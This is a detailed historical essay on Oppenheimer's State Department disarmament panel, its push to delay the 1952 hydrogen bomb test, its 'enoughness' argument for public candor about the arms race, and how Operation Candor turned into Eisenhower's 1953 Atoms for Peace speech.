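# Oppenheimer's disarmament panel and Operation Candor as a precedent for public candor about AI risk

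## Atomic secrecy and the creation of the panel

The US State Department Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, a group of five advisers chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, worked from April 1952 to January 1953. In its secret final report, the panel urged officials to tell Americans the main facts of the nuclear arms race and what those facts implied, a practice it called candor. President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office that January, liked the idea. His staff planned a series of broadcast talks called Operation Candor but later dropped it, and on 8 December 1953 Eisenhower instead gave his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations.

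The panel had to consider how much officials who know of a technology's dangers should tell everyone else, a question that now arises about artificial intelligence. Many readers know the period from Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun* (1995), a history of how the United States and the Soviet Union built the hydrogen bomb. People who work on AI read it for its detailed account of how scientists and officials decided, in secret and in fear of a rival, whether to build a weapon far more dangerous than those they already had.

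The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to fuse forms of hydrogen. The first American thermonuclear device yielded about ten megatons (the energy of ten million tons of TNT), roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

The Soviet Union exploded its first fission bomb in August 1949. The United States learned of the test from a radioactive sample that an Air Force plane collected east of the Kamchatka peninsula on 3 September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme and guarded its secrets, convened a review group under the engineer Vannevar Bush, with Oppenheimer among its members. President Harry Truman announced the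 test to the country on 23 September. Bush later based an argument on the fact that the test had been detected without anyone entering Soviet territory.

The news started a dispute inside the government over whether to try for a hydrogen bomb, which no one yet knew how to make. The AEC's General Advisory Committee, a body of scientists that Oppenheimer also chaired, unanimously hoped the country could avoid developing it. Two of its members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed that nations pledge together not to build the weapon. They added that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any nation that broke the pledge. McGeorge Bundy, later the panel's secretary, reconstructed this debate in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found no record that anyone had asked either man to elaborate.

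The State Department leaned toward building the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Arneson, who advised Secretary of State Dean Acheson on atomic energy, recalled in an oral history for the Truman Library that Acheson and the department's three other principals on the question all thought there was no real choice, since the Russians would build the weapon if the Americans did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers for seven minutes, approved their recommendation to go ahead, and announced publicly that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or super bomb".

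### What the law kept secret

Congress wrote atomic secrecy into law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created the category of "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. According to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced life imprisonment or death.

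The act was new in covering a whole subject. Earlier government secrets had been temporary, and officials had made them. Under the act, information about atomic weapons was secret as soon as it existed, whoever produced it and wherever; people later called it "born secret". The AEC found this awkward to enforce. When physicists outside the programme published articles with titles like "How to Make an Atom Bomb", censoring a passage would confirm that it contained a real secret, and approving one would seem to vouch for it, so the commission settled on saying "no comment". Officials who wanted to correct a false belief about the arsenal in public faced the same difficulty, because the correction might itself be restricted data.

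A careful newspaper reader in 1952 still knew a fair amount. Within days of Hiroshima, the government had published the Smyth Report, its own history of the wartime bomb project, which explained the basic physics of the chain reaction and the techniques for making bomb fuel. The reader also knew that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb and that Truman had ordered work on a bigger one. In November 1949, a senator had said on live television that American scientists were working on a weapon "a thousand times" as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, though by Bundy's count nearly three weeks passed before a newspaper followed up the story.

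The United States kept secret how many atomic bombs it had, how many it expected to have, and how many it thought the Soviet Union had. According to the *Notes for Chapter Eleven* of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, it had about fifty in mid-1948, and that November the AEC told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to expect some 400 within three years. The growth in the power of each bomb was also hard to follow. An expert told the panel in June 1952 that fission bombs had improved so much since 1945 that a single one could totally destroy any American city except a very few of the largest. The expert thought ordinary Americans pictured their own country delivering such a blow and gave little thought to receiving one.

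Secrecy also kept well-placed officials ignorant. George Kennan, head of the State Department's planning staff in 1949 and Acheson's senior adviser on the hydrogen bomb question, never knew how many bombs his country had or how powerful they were, and according to Bundy, he never asked. Few officials took part in decisions about the weapons. James Lay was executive secretary of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee of senior officials on foreign and military policy. His *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Lay, 1952) set out rules that Truman approved in September 1952. Before any decision on production goals, preparatory deployment or use, the president wanted advice from a committee made up of the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the AEC.

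### Acheson's five consultants

Acheson commissioned the panel, and his department announced it on 28 April 1952. Earlier that month, the United States had submitted a plan to the United Nations' new Disarmament Commission for countries to disclose their forces and let others verify them. Acheson wanted outside advice on that work and on disarmament policy in general.

The two best-known members had helped create the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed it, and now headed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Bush, of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, had run the government's wartime research office and helped persuade Franklin Roosevelt's administration to start the project. John Dickey, the president of Dartmouth College, and Joseph Johnson, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, were both former State Department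 officials. Allen Dulles was deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. The members recruited Bundy, then an associate professor of government at Harvard, as executive secretary.

At a private meeting on 6 May, the members broadened their assignment to ask whether serious work on disarmament could do anything for American security at all, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952). Oppenheimer warned that the answer might be no. He also insisted that every member get a full "Q" clearance, the AEC's permit for access to restricted data, because they could not otherwise discuss what they had in mind.

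They met the department's officials the same day, and Dickey asked how long public support for rearmament would last. Paul Nitze, the director of the Policy Planning Staff and a lead architect of the administration's Cold War strategy, replied that the department could not hold back from something vitally necessary just because it was not assured of broad public support. The panel eventually gave the public a larger role than Nitze did.

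Over the following months the panel consulted officials from the State and Defense Departments and the AEC, and the American delegates to the UN commission. It also called in outside experts. Bundy left their names out of the minutes of a three-day session in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June. In *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952), he explained that the panel wanted to keep its witnesses anonymous, and cautioned that the minutes made the discussion look more settled than it was.

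The witnesses disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay new and larger weapons, because the Soviet government would go ahead with its own anyway. A scientist thought that an American success would greatly stimulate Soviet work, and that without it the Soviet Union might not have proceeded, since the hydrogen bomb was more a weapon of horror than one for deciding wars. Neither could prove their case, and the panel's first proposal depended largely on which of them was right.

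### The proposal to postpone the Mike test

The AEC and the armed services were preparing to test a thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952 at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. They called the device Mike and the test series Ivy, so historians usually call the test Ivy Mike. The device weighed about 80 tons, far too much for any bomber to carry. Planners expected the first usable weapons about 18 months after a successful test.

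As an alternative, Bush had suggested at the 6 May meeting that the United States could offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The United States could then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviet government kept its word. Bush offered this only as an illustration, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). But the members agreed that month to develop a proposal for postponing the test, and Bush took the case to Acheson in person.

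Bush gave Acheson two reasons to postpone the test. The first was that it was scheduled for three days before the presidential election of 4 November, in which Truman was not running. Bush thought it improper for an outgoing administration to leave its successor a more dangerous world that the successor had no say in making. The second was that the test would end the chance of a ban on thermonuclear testing, because one country would then know that the device worked. A ban would block the weapon, since nobody could be sure of having a working one without testing it, and each side could check on the other from outside because a thermonuclear explosion was too large to hide.

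Around the start of September, the panel made a fuller case for delay in a paper called "The Timing of the Thermonuclear Test". It argued that a successful test would show Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible and give their government an urgent reason to build one. The debris might also carry clues to the American design (historians have disagreed about this, but Soviet equipment was probably not good enough for the analysis). The United States and its allies had more targets worth a hydrogen bomb than the Soviet bloc did, so the West might be worse off if both sides had the weapon. The panel argued that the country could safely wait because it had a large lead in fission bombs.

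State Department officials objected from the start. John Ferguson, Nitze's deputy, doubted the value of a pledge without inspection, because American diplomats were telling the UN that disclosure and verification had to come before any disarmament. Nitze objected more forcefully in his reply to Acheson, arguing that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it by testing. He warned that detection from outside might not always work, and that Soviet leaders would never accept inspectors if it failed. He also thought that an American hydrogen bomb, on top of the lead in fission bombs, might frighten the Soviet government into a disarmament agreement.

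Nitze had the stronger argument about Soviet intentions. Bundy regarded the ban as a missed opportunity but found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever hesitated over the weapon, and they tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953. That test also counts against Nitze's last point, since the American lead had not frightened them into stopping. The record favours Bush on detection. American aircraft had detected the 1949 Soviet explosion, and when Bundy wrote, the ban on atmospheric tests that began in 1963 had lasted almost twenty years without inspectors.

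The danger of a broken promise depended partly on whether the United States could catch up. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later compared the two countries' programmes and concluded that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still have caught up in time, protected by its far larger stock of fission bombs. Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically, because no president could have escaped blame for standing aside while the Soviet Union went ahead. But York and Bundy were judging unilateral restraint, and a mutual ban would have been easier to defend.

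Acheson does not seem to have approached the question with an open mind. Oppenheimer and Dickey had asked to see him alone, and he invited them to lunch at his farm on Saturday, 6 September. The day before, according to a memorandum from his office (Kitchen, 1952), Acheson wanted to talk with Nitze, Arneson and Ferguson about why a standstill "would not be good". The memorandum also records the panel's worry that if it wrote a report, a journalist like one of the Alsop brothers, well-known columnists, would keep prying until it came out. Acheson wondered whether to ask for only an oral report, and would not keep any papers at his farm overnight. His department's UN bureau did not want to appear to suppress whatever the panel wrote.

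At an NSC meeting in October 1952, Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, quickly dismissed the proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. Truman never saw the request, but he let it be known that he would accept a short delay past the election if someone found a technical reason for one. An AEC commissioner flew to Enewetak to look for a reason, but the weather favoured the planned date and the test went ahead.

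The argument, from Bush's suggestion in May to Lovett's remark about the papers, took place in secret. Voters chose a president on 4 November without knowing that the government had exploded a thermonuclear device a few days earlier, or that some of its own advisers had asked it to wait. According to the *Official History of the USAEC*, Eisenhower learned of the explosion after winning, from a top secret memorandum in which the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, wrote that "we have detonated the first full-scale thermonuclear device".

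Officials then disagreed over whether to tell the public anything. The Atomic Energy Commission (1952) had drafted a statement that acknowledged an "experimental device" and ruled out releasing any further facts. Lovett opposed even a brief announcement because it could make it harder to investigate and punish security breaches, according to the National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952). The AEC did announce the test, but only as experiments "contributing to thermonuclear weapons research". Wadsworth passed the news to local civil defense directors in *Statement by Acting FCDA Administrator J. J. Wadsworth*, but could add little to earlier official announcements.

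By then the panel had turned to its main report. Oppenheimer had told a State Department colleague in September that it would not be ready until after the new year. The members delivered it to Acheson around 9 January 1953, about eleven days before Eisenhower's inauguration.

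## Why the panel asked the government to be candid

Oppenheimer and Bundy drafted most of the panel's report, "Armaments and American Policy". Dickey and Johnson did much to make its conclusions stark. The members described where the arms race was heading, then asked what the United States could still do about it, starting with what Americans knew.

### The argument in the panel's report

The panel expected the United States and the Soviet Union each to build thousands of nuclear weapons. Being ahead would then matter little, but both countries could do terrible damage. Yet American policy was based on the assumption that being ahead would matter. Oppenheimer (1953) summed up the policy as "Let us keep ahead" in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, the essay in which he later made much of the panel's argument public.

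The panel argued that having more bombs than the Soviet Union would eventually stop protecting Americans. The historian Ira Chernus, in *Candor And Korea*, quotes its prediction that the Soviet Union would someday have "enough" bombs to destroy American civilization, "no matter how many more we ourselves may have". The idea that a country can have enough bombs to devastate its enemy, however many more the enemy has, became known as enoughness. Dulles particularly wanted the public to hear about it.

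Stockpile figures that became available decades later show how this can happen. The United States had 299 nuclear weapons in 1950 and 2,422 in 1955. Historians estimate that the Soviet Union had about 5 in 1950 and about 200 in 1955. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 bombs are enough to devastate either country. In 1950 the United States had enough and the Soviet Union did not. By 1955 the American lead had grown from 294 bombs to more than 2,200, but the Soviet Union had passed 100, so American cities were less protected despite the larger lead. Doubling the American stockpile in 1955 would not have changed that. If the threshold were 300, the Soviet Union would have crossed it a little later.

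The example counts the bombs each country owned, but only bombs that reach their targets do damage. In 1955 the Soviet Union still had few aircraft that could reach American cities. The United States might also have destroyed many Soviet bombs on the ground by striking first. So a lead could still have some military value even when a simple count suggested it had none. But the panel was looking further ahead, to a time when both stockpiles would be so large that even a small surviving fraction might be enough.

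The panel thought that such a world might have "a strange stability", because everyone would understand that it was suicidal to "throw the switch". But it did not expect the world to be calm, because statesmen would have to decide against rash action "not just once, but every time". Even a small risk adds up when leaders take it repeatedly. If they had a 99 percent chance of avoiding war in each crisis (an invented figure), their chance of getting through fifty crises would be only about 60 percent. The United States and the Soviet Union got through the Cold War without a nuclear war, but that record cannot show how much they owed to stability and how much to luck.

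A disarmament treaty could have reduced the danger, but the panel had little hope of one because the American and Soviet systems were so different and it thought the Soviet government was so deceitful. Oppenheimer described this as a problem of timing, since the two countries would be able to destroy each other long before anyone could reasonably expect their political conflict to ease.

The government would therefore have to live with the arms race for years and keep adjusting its policy. According to Chernus, the panel called "flexibility—freedom of action" the first basic requirement of American policy. But Oppenheimer wrote that existing plans included "a rather rigid commitment" to a massive atomic attack on the enemy at the start of a war. He wanted the country to be free to question those plans and to negotiate if an opportunity came, and he did not think it had that freedom in 1953.

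Public ignorance made policy harder to change. People who believed that a lead in bombs kept them safe would see little reason to pay for air defenses or to reconsider how the country planned to fight. The panel found that neither the people nor the government had "a responsible awareness of this danger", and it worried more about complacency than about hysteria.

### The five recommendations

The panel made five recommendations to the government:

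- Reduce nuclear secrecy and be more candid with the American public.
- Communicate better with allies about nuclear weapons.
- Pay more attention to defending North America against Soviet air attack.
- Disengage from the disarmament discussions at the United Nations, which the panel thought consisted mostly of slogans.
- Communicate better with the Soviet Union.

The recommendation on candor takes up about four pages in the State Department's published edition of the report, roughly twice as many as any other recommendation. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an account of Oppenheimer's career and the later case against him, the panel wanted the government to be candid toward the public and "at least equally toward its own elected representatives and responsible officials". The panel thought that members of Congress and people inside the government also lacked facts they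 needed.

### Oppenheimer's public version

Because the report was secret, Oppenheimer had to leave things out when he argued for candor. In February 1953 he presented some of its conclusions in an off-the-record talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private foreign policy organisation in New York, and then sent copies of the talk to some prominent journalists and analysts. In July, the council's magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* both published his essay based on the talk.

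Oppenheimer told his readers that he had to reveal the nature of the arms race "without revealing anything". He offered what he called a casual and perhaps too rough guess that the Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States in atomic weapons, and that its operations were about half as big as the American ones had been four years earlier. His guess seems to have been good. According to the History News Network, the United States had around 170 atomic bombs during the hydrogen bomb debate in late 1949. Half of that is 85, and historians now estimate that the Soviet Union had about 120 in 1953. The match is loose, because Oppenheimer was comparing the scale of the two programmes rather than their numbers of bombs. Few of his readers could have made this calculation, because the American figure was secret.

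Oppenheimer argued that a four-year lead would mean little in ten years. By then, he wrote, America's twenty-thousandth bomb "will not in any deep strategic sense offset their two-thousandth". Both numbers were far larger than either country's stockpile in 1953. He allowed that the extra bombs might help supply a long war, but they would not stop the Soviet Union from destroying the United States, which is the point of enoughness. In the essay's best-known passage, he compared the two countries to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

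### What officials should say

Oppenheimer wanted the government to tell people what its atomic weapons were like and what they would probably do, roughly how many it had, and how all this was likely to change over the next few years. He also wanted it to publish its general estimate of where the Soviet Union stood. He thought people needed at least approximate figures, from someone with authority.

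The information had to come from officials because the press had already published a great deal, "some true, and much largely false". A patient analyst could extract the truth from it, but ordinary readers could not tell which parts to believe, and government statements that the country had made "substantial progress" did not help them.

Oppenheimer accepted that some important facts about atomic energy should stay secret, at least for a time, though he did not list them. He also thought officials should discuss privately whether and how to approach the Soviet government. As a first step, he proposed publishing at least "what, in all reason, the enemy must now know". Keeping such facts secret would hide them only from Americans and their allies.

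The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Officials would have to guess what the Soviet government knew, and they could not easily check their guesses. An enemy can also learn from an official statement which of its own estimates are right, a problem that lay behind the AEC's "no comment" policy. Oppenheimer's answer was that it would be good for peace if the Soviet government knew the basic facts, and very dangerous if it did not.

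Oppenheimer also addressed the worry that the truth would drive Americans to despair or make them too willing to accept a preventive war, meaning an attack on the Soviet Union before it became more dangerous. He replied that the country was in more danger if it did not look at the threat, because it might then "back into" it. This does not fully answer the objection, because someone who learned that the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs could conclude that the United States should attack before then. Oppenheimer gave no evidence that an informed public would reject that conclusion. He said only that every responsible group with whom he had discussed the facts candidly had come away anxious and somber.

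It is less clear what the panel wanted people to do with the information. Oppenheimer expected them to have "a new freedom to face" some of the hard problems, but he did not tie this to a particular policy. Chernus argues, more sceptically, that the panel wanted the government to release whatever information it needed to win support for its changing policies and for higher taxes. This is partly plausible, since voters would have to pay for stronger air defenses. But it does not explain why the panel asked for candor toward officials at least as much as toward the public, or why the panel considered the government complacent too. Chernus's case is stronger against the officials who later turned the advice into a publicity campaign.

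### How candor supported the other recommendations

Allies needed much the same facts as Americans did, so Oppenheimer thought candor at home would make candor abroad easier. Atomic weapons were already part of the plans for defending Europe, yet Europeans knew little about how many there were or what they would do. Europeans were easier to attack because they lived much closer to Soviet bases. He was troubled to read that the main reason not to use atomic weapons in Korea was that allies would dislike it. He thought the decision should not rest on the views of governments that knew less than the United States did, whether or not using the weapons was right.

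Air defense depended on candor because people had to understand why the United States needed it despite its lead in bombs. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had estimated that the country might, with luck, intercept 20 to 30 percent of an attack. If 100 bombs are enough, as in the earlier illustration, the Soviet Union would then have to send about 125 to 143, and it would take only slightly longer to have enough. Oppenheimer thought a better defense could gain time and help deter an attack, though he did not claim that any defense would solve the problem permanently.

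He also expected defenses to help with arms control. Inspectors could never account for every bomb's worth of material, so a country might hide a few weapons. But if both sides had much smaller forces and the other side had good defenses, a country would have to cheat on a large scale to gain a decisive advantage, and inspectors would probably notice.

The panel's advice on the UN and on the Soviet Union also fits with candor. A government that had told its citizens how dangerous the arms race was would find it hard to keep offering them slogans about disarmament. Anything it told them would also reach the Soviet government. The "strange stability" required leaders on both sides to understand that a nuclear war would be suicidal, so a public statement could help in Moscow too. Oppenheimer left both recommendations out of the three reforms in his essay, and gave communication with the Soviet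 government as an example of something he could not properly write about.

### Citizens' claims and officials' mistakes

The panel argued for candor mostly on the grounds that secrecy leads officials to make worse decisions. It relied less on the argument that citizens have a right to know about a danger to their lives, whether or not telling them improves policy.

Oppenheimer argued in his essay that candor helps a democracy work well, and he supported this with general observations. He wrote that the country's political vitality came partly from a public that was confident it knew the truth, and that no responsible person would offer an opinion on a subject where someone else had the facts. He never mentioned a right to know. He came closest to an argument about consent when he pointed out that the arsenal would not have grown if Congress had refused the money. Members of Congress could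 hardly make that choice well without knowing what they were paying for.

Oppenheimer had more evidence that secrecy harmed officials' judgment. An ex-president who had been briefed on the Soviet atomic programme had publicly doubted all the conclusions that experts drew from the evidence. Oppenheimer didn't name him but clearly meant Truman. A distinguished scientist who had helped lead the wartime bomb project then repeated the doubt, as did General Leslie Groves, the officer who had been in overall charge of it. Neither man still had access to the evidence, and Oppenheimer called their public advice wrong.

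These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Truman had seen the secret information and still doubted it, and Oppenheimer could only suggest that "perhaps" secrecy had stopped Truman from talking it through. Some doubt was reasonable, since Oppenheimer had warned earlier in the essay that the evidence might show only what the Soviet government wanted Americans to think. Groves and the scientist fit the argument better because they lacked the facts. But they spoke out anyway, which counts against the claim that responsible people stay silent when they know that others are better informed.

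Oppenheimer's other example was a senior officer of the Air Defense Command. The officer had said that American policy was to protect the bombers that would strike back, and not really to protect the country, because protecting the country was such a big job that it would interfere with retaliation. Oppenheimer called this a folly that could arise only when people who knew the facts had nobody to discuss them with. But the officer may have been describing a strategy the Air Force preferred. Kennan would have been a better example, because he advised on the hydrogen bomb without knowing how many bombs the country already had.

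Even if secrecy caused these mistakes, the government could have fixed many of them by sharing the facts with more officials, without telling the public. Some insiders were already challenging Air Force thinking. In the summer of 1952, scientists and military strategists met at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, with Oppenheimer in a minor role, to study defense against atomic attack. As *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes, they recommended work on early-warning radar and concluded that the country could not rely on offensive strikes alone. The Air Force took this as a slight to its bomber force. The participants knew the facts and could discuss them, but they still had to overcome the resistance of a powerful service. Public pressure might have helped, which is a reason to tell citizens as well as officials.

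## How Operation Candor became the Atoms for Peace speech

Eisenhower seemed an unlikely ally for the panel. When an AEC official briefed him on the Mike test in November 1952, Eisenhower saw no reason to tell the Russians anything about it. Hewlett and Holl write in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that he accepted the AEC's vague announcement only after learning that it repeated the previous year's wording.

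But Eisenhower also thought that Americans often opposed necessary programmes because they did not know the facts. For example, he believed people would never have allowed such a hasty demobilisation if they had known how strong the Soviet forces were in 1945, according to a press report on his plans, *Operation Candor* (1953). Oppenheimer had hoped that an informed public would help the country question its plans, whereas Eisenhower mostly hoped that it would support them.

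### The council's version of candor

The National Security Council took up the panel's report in February 1953. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant for national security, told the council that the panel was very disturbed by public apathy about the atomic problem. The council's staff turned the panel's advice into a policy paper, NSC 151, dated 8 May. According to *Candor And Korea*, NSC 151 proposed "an affirmative policy of candor toward the American people", which would win their support for "necessary governmental actions". The staff wanted to avoid both too little public fear, which might leave the armed forces underfunded, and too much, which might lead to overspending.

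NSC 151 also asked government information programmes to teach that an atomic weapon "differs only in degree from other weapons". If the public accepted this, the government would have more freedom to use its forces. The panel had asked for freedom of action too, but Oppenheimer wanted the freedom to reconsider a massive atomic attack. Eisenhower's view was closer to his staff's. At a council meeting in March about using atomic bombs in Korea, he and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the "taboos" around such weapons would somehow have to go.

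When the council discussed candor again on 27 May, Treasury Secretary George Humphrey objected to telling Americans such grim facts before the government could say concretely how it would defend them against an atomic attack. Eisenhower replied that a free government needs a well-informed public. That was a good reason to tell people eventually, but Humphrey had objected to the timing, and the same concern arose again when Eisenhower read the drafts.

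Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy and from July the chairman of the AEC, also complained that the name Operation Candor implied the government had been less than candid before, according to the blogger johnw in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*. johnw points out that this was true. Eisenhower's answer about a well-informed public applied here too, but by July the draft speech called for "plain speaking" instead of "candor". johnw suspects that the change was a concession to Strauss.

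Strauss's deeper concern was secrecy. According to *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019), a reader's notes on Hewlett and Holl's history, he disagreed with the operation but would not attack it directly. Eisenhower shared some of his concern. Oppenheimer had assured the president that candor would not require giving away technical secrets, but the July draft went further and promised to reveal nothing "which could be useful to an unfriendly power". Almost any fact about the arsenal might be useful to the Soviet government, so Eisenhower could have said little if he had followed that promise strictly.

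On 27 May, the day he answered Humphrey, Eisenhower seems to have advised the AEC to keep the public confused about fission and fusion. Gordon Dean, then the AEC's chairman, recorded the advice in his diary, noting that the president also wanted the words "thermonuclear", "fusion" and "hydrogen" left out of its press releases. The note became public in 1979, during an inquiry into fallout from the Nevada tests. It is Dean's record of a conversation, so Eisenhower's exact words are uncertain, but the advice fits Eisenhower's reaction to the Mike test. The distinction also mattered to the panel's argument, because a country needs far fewer hydrogen bombs than fission bombs to have enough, and people who confused the two could not see how quickly the danger was growing.

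### Jackson's broadcasts and drafts

The council gave the work to C. D. Jackson, a former Time-Life executive who advised Eisenhower on psychological strategy, or how to influence opinion at home and abroad. Jackson would draft an opening speech for the president. The Psychological Strategy Board, a government committee he chaired, would plan the rest with help from the Advertising Council, a private group that ran public service campaigns.

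Jackson's colleagues said privately that they cared more about morale than about information. James Lambie, who headed the project, told the White House chief of staff, Sherman Adams, that "candidness is a mere tool" and that the operation was largely inspirational. Adams agreed and called it "fiber-toughening for the long pull". Both remarks, which appear in *Candor And Korea*, are strong evidence for Chernus's view that the campaign was mainly persuasion, because neither man was speaking to the public.

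The plan of 22 July had the same emphasis. It called for six fifteen-minute programmes on radio and television, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat*. The topics included the nature of Communism, Soviet military and economic strength, the threat to the United States, alliances and the United Nations, and Communism at home. The speakers would include J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. In the last programme, Eisenhower would ask citizens to support civil defense, buy savings bonds, give blood and preserve democratic freedoms. The panel had wanted people to understand a specific change in their military position, but a series covering the Cold War so generally would have obscured it.

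The version that reached the press was more ambitious. *Operation Candor* described seven speeches, the first due in early October. Eisenhower would reveal secret information about the American and Soviet atomic positions. If Eisenhower agreed, Strauss would then discuss Soviet atomic strength with Allen Dulles, who had served on the panel and now directed the CIA, and they might estimate the Soviet stockpile. But the talks on atomic strategy were the least advanced. Officials had nearly finished easier ones, like the talk on the United Nations, but were still discussing what to say about the bombs.

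Eisenhower complained that Jackson's drafts of the opening speech told too much or too little and were uniformly dull. According to johnw, who gives no source for the remark, Eisenhower said they contained only a Soviet attack and an American counterattack, "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end". He did not want to "scare the country to death". But the panel had also found little hope of a way out, so a speech faithful to its report was likely to be gloomy.

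The July draft shows how much Eisenhower might have disclosed. He would have told Americans that the Soviet stockpile could already injure the country gravely if the bombs reached their targets. According to johnw, he would also have said that Soviet bombs "may now already be counted in three figures" and might number over a thousand in a few years. Historians' later estimate of about 120 Soviet weapons in 1953 supports the three-figure count. Oppenheimer had asked for approximate numbers like these from someone with authority.

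The draft still missed part of his argument. It warned that a larger Soviet attack would "substantially" impair the country's ability to carry on the war, which implied that the war would be long. It also compared the two sides' strength without explaining that a lead would eventually stop protecting American cities. Eisenhower rejected this draft too.

### The Soviet test and the atomic pool

On 8 August, the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Four days later, Soviet scientists tested a partly thermonuclear device. The test made the panel's warning more urgent but the speech harder to write, because officials did not yet know what the Soviet Union had built. In September, Strauss told Eisenhower that the evidence was incomplete but Soviet scientists were making substantial progress, according to the Eisenhower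 Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*.

In 1952 the panel had worried that one of the Alsop brothers, who were newspaper columnists, would get hold of its work. Both brothers wrote about Operation Candor in September 1953. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, Stewart Alsop reported on 21 September that Eisenhower was helping to draft the main speech, and that some officials feared candor would cause political trouble or undermine public confidence. In their column, the brothers also blamed advocates of maximum security at the Pentagon and the AEC, and diplomats who feared the public would demand impulsive remedies.

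Those diplomats were worried about more than the public. On 8 September, Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles that the cost of an endless arms race might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war "at the most propitious moment". Historians generally agree that he rejected preventive war. But knowing the facts had led him to consider it, and Oppenheimer had given little reason to think the public would not do the same.

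Eisenhower was replying to a proposal from Dulles for a "spectacular effort" to relax world tensions. Within days he had his own idea, which Cutler passed on to Jackson and Strauss in a memorandum on 10 September. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give the United Nations a fixed amount of fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors, for peaceful use. Jackson also credited Eisenhower with the idea in a 1955 letter but dated it to August, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development of Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace proposal*. Cutler's memorandum is probably more reliable on the date because he wrote it at the time.

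Cutler noted that the proposal could set an amount that the American stockpile could spare but the Soviet Union would struggle to match. Strauss replied on 17 September that the idea deserved study but was impractical for the moment, because the United States knew too little about Soviet stocks and production. In October, Cutler told Eisenhower that such proposals were valuable less for the chance that the Soviet government would accept than for the opportunity to adopt a better long-term policy once it had refused.

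That autumn, Eisenhower's staff gave up the broadcasts and kept the presidential speech. The leaks probably hurt the series, and many officials had never wanted it. The pool let Eisenhower describe the danger and still end with something hopeful, which solved a problem he had complained about since the summer.

At a press conference on 8 October, before the speech, Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviet Union could now attack the United States with atomic weapons and that this ability would grow. He also said he did not intend to disclose the details of American atomic strength. His statement was close to what the panel wanted people to know about their own danger, though it gave no numbers.

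### What Eisenhower told the United Nations

Eisenhower showed the speech to British and French leaders at a meeting in Bermuda in early December, then flew to New York and delivered it on 8 December. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the General Assembly that the United States had conducted 42 test explosions since the first in 1945. The table compares the rest of the speech with the advice given by the panel and in Oppenheimer's essay.

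| What the panel or Oppenheimer wanted | What Eisenhower said or did in the speech |
|---|---|
| Describe the weapons and what they would do | Said that atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and that hydrogen weapons were in the range of millions of tons of TNT |
| Say roughly how many the country had | Gave no number, but said that the stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War |
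| Explain how the position would change over the next few years | Said that the American stockpile grew daily and that other countries would eventually learn to make the weapons, with no dates |
| Publish an estimate of where the Soviet Union stood | Mentioned several Soviet tests, at least one of them involving thermonuclear reactions, but gave no estimate of the stockpile |
| Explain that a lead would not protect the country | Said that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack |
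| Improve air defense, without promising too much | Said that no amount of spending on defense could guarantee the safety of cities |
| Withdraw from the disarmament discussions at the UN | Made a new proposal there |
| Communicate better with the Soviet Union | Offered private talks with the countries principally involved |

Eisenhower's speech was strongest on enoughness. He told a worldwide audience that superiority would not save a country's cities, and that an attacker with enough bombs could get some through even the strongest defense. Oppenheimer had made the same argument to the readers of *Foreign Affairs*, but it carried more weight from a president and former general.

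The speech was much less informative about the arsenal. A common estimate puts the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War at about three megatons. If "many times" that total meant ten times, the stockpile had about 30 megatons. That could be 1,500 bombs of 20 kilotons, about the size of the first ones, or 60 bombs of 500 kilotons. A listener could not tell which was closer. According to figures the government released decades later, the stockpile held 1,169 bombs at the end of 1953.

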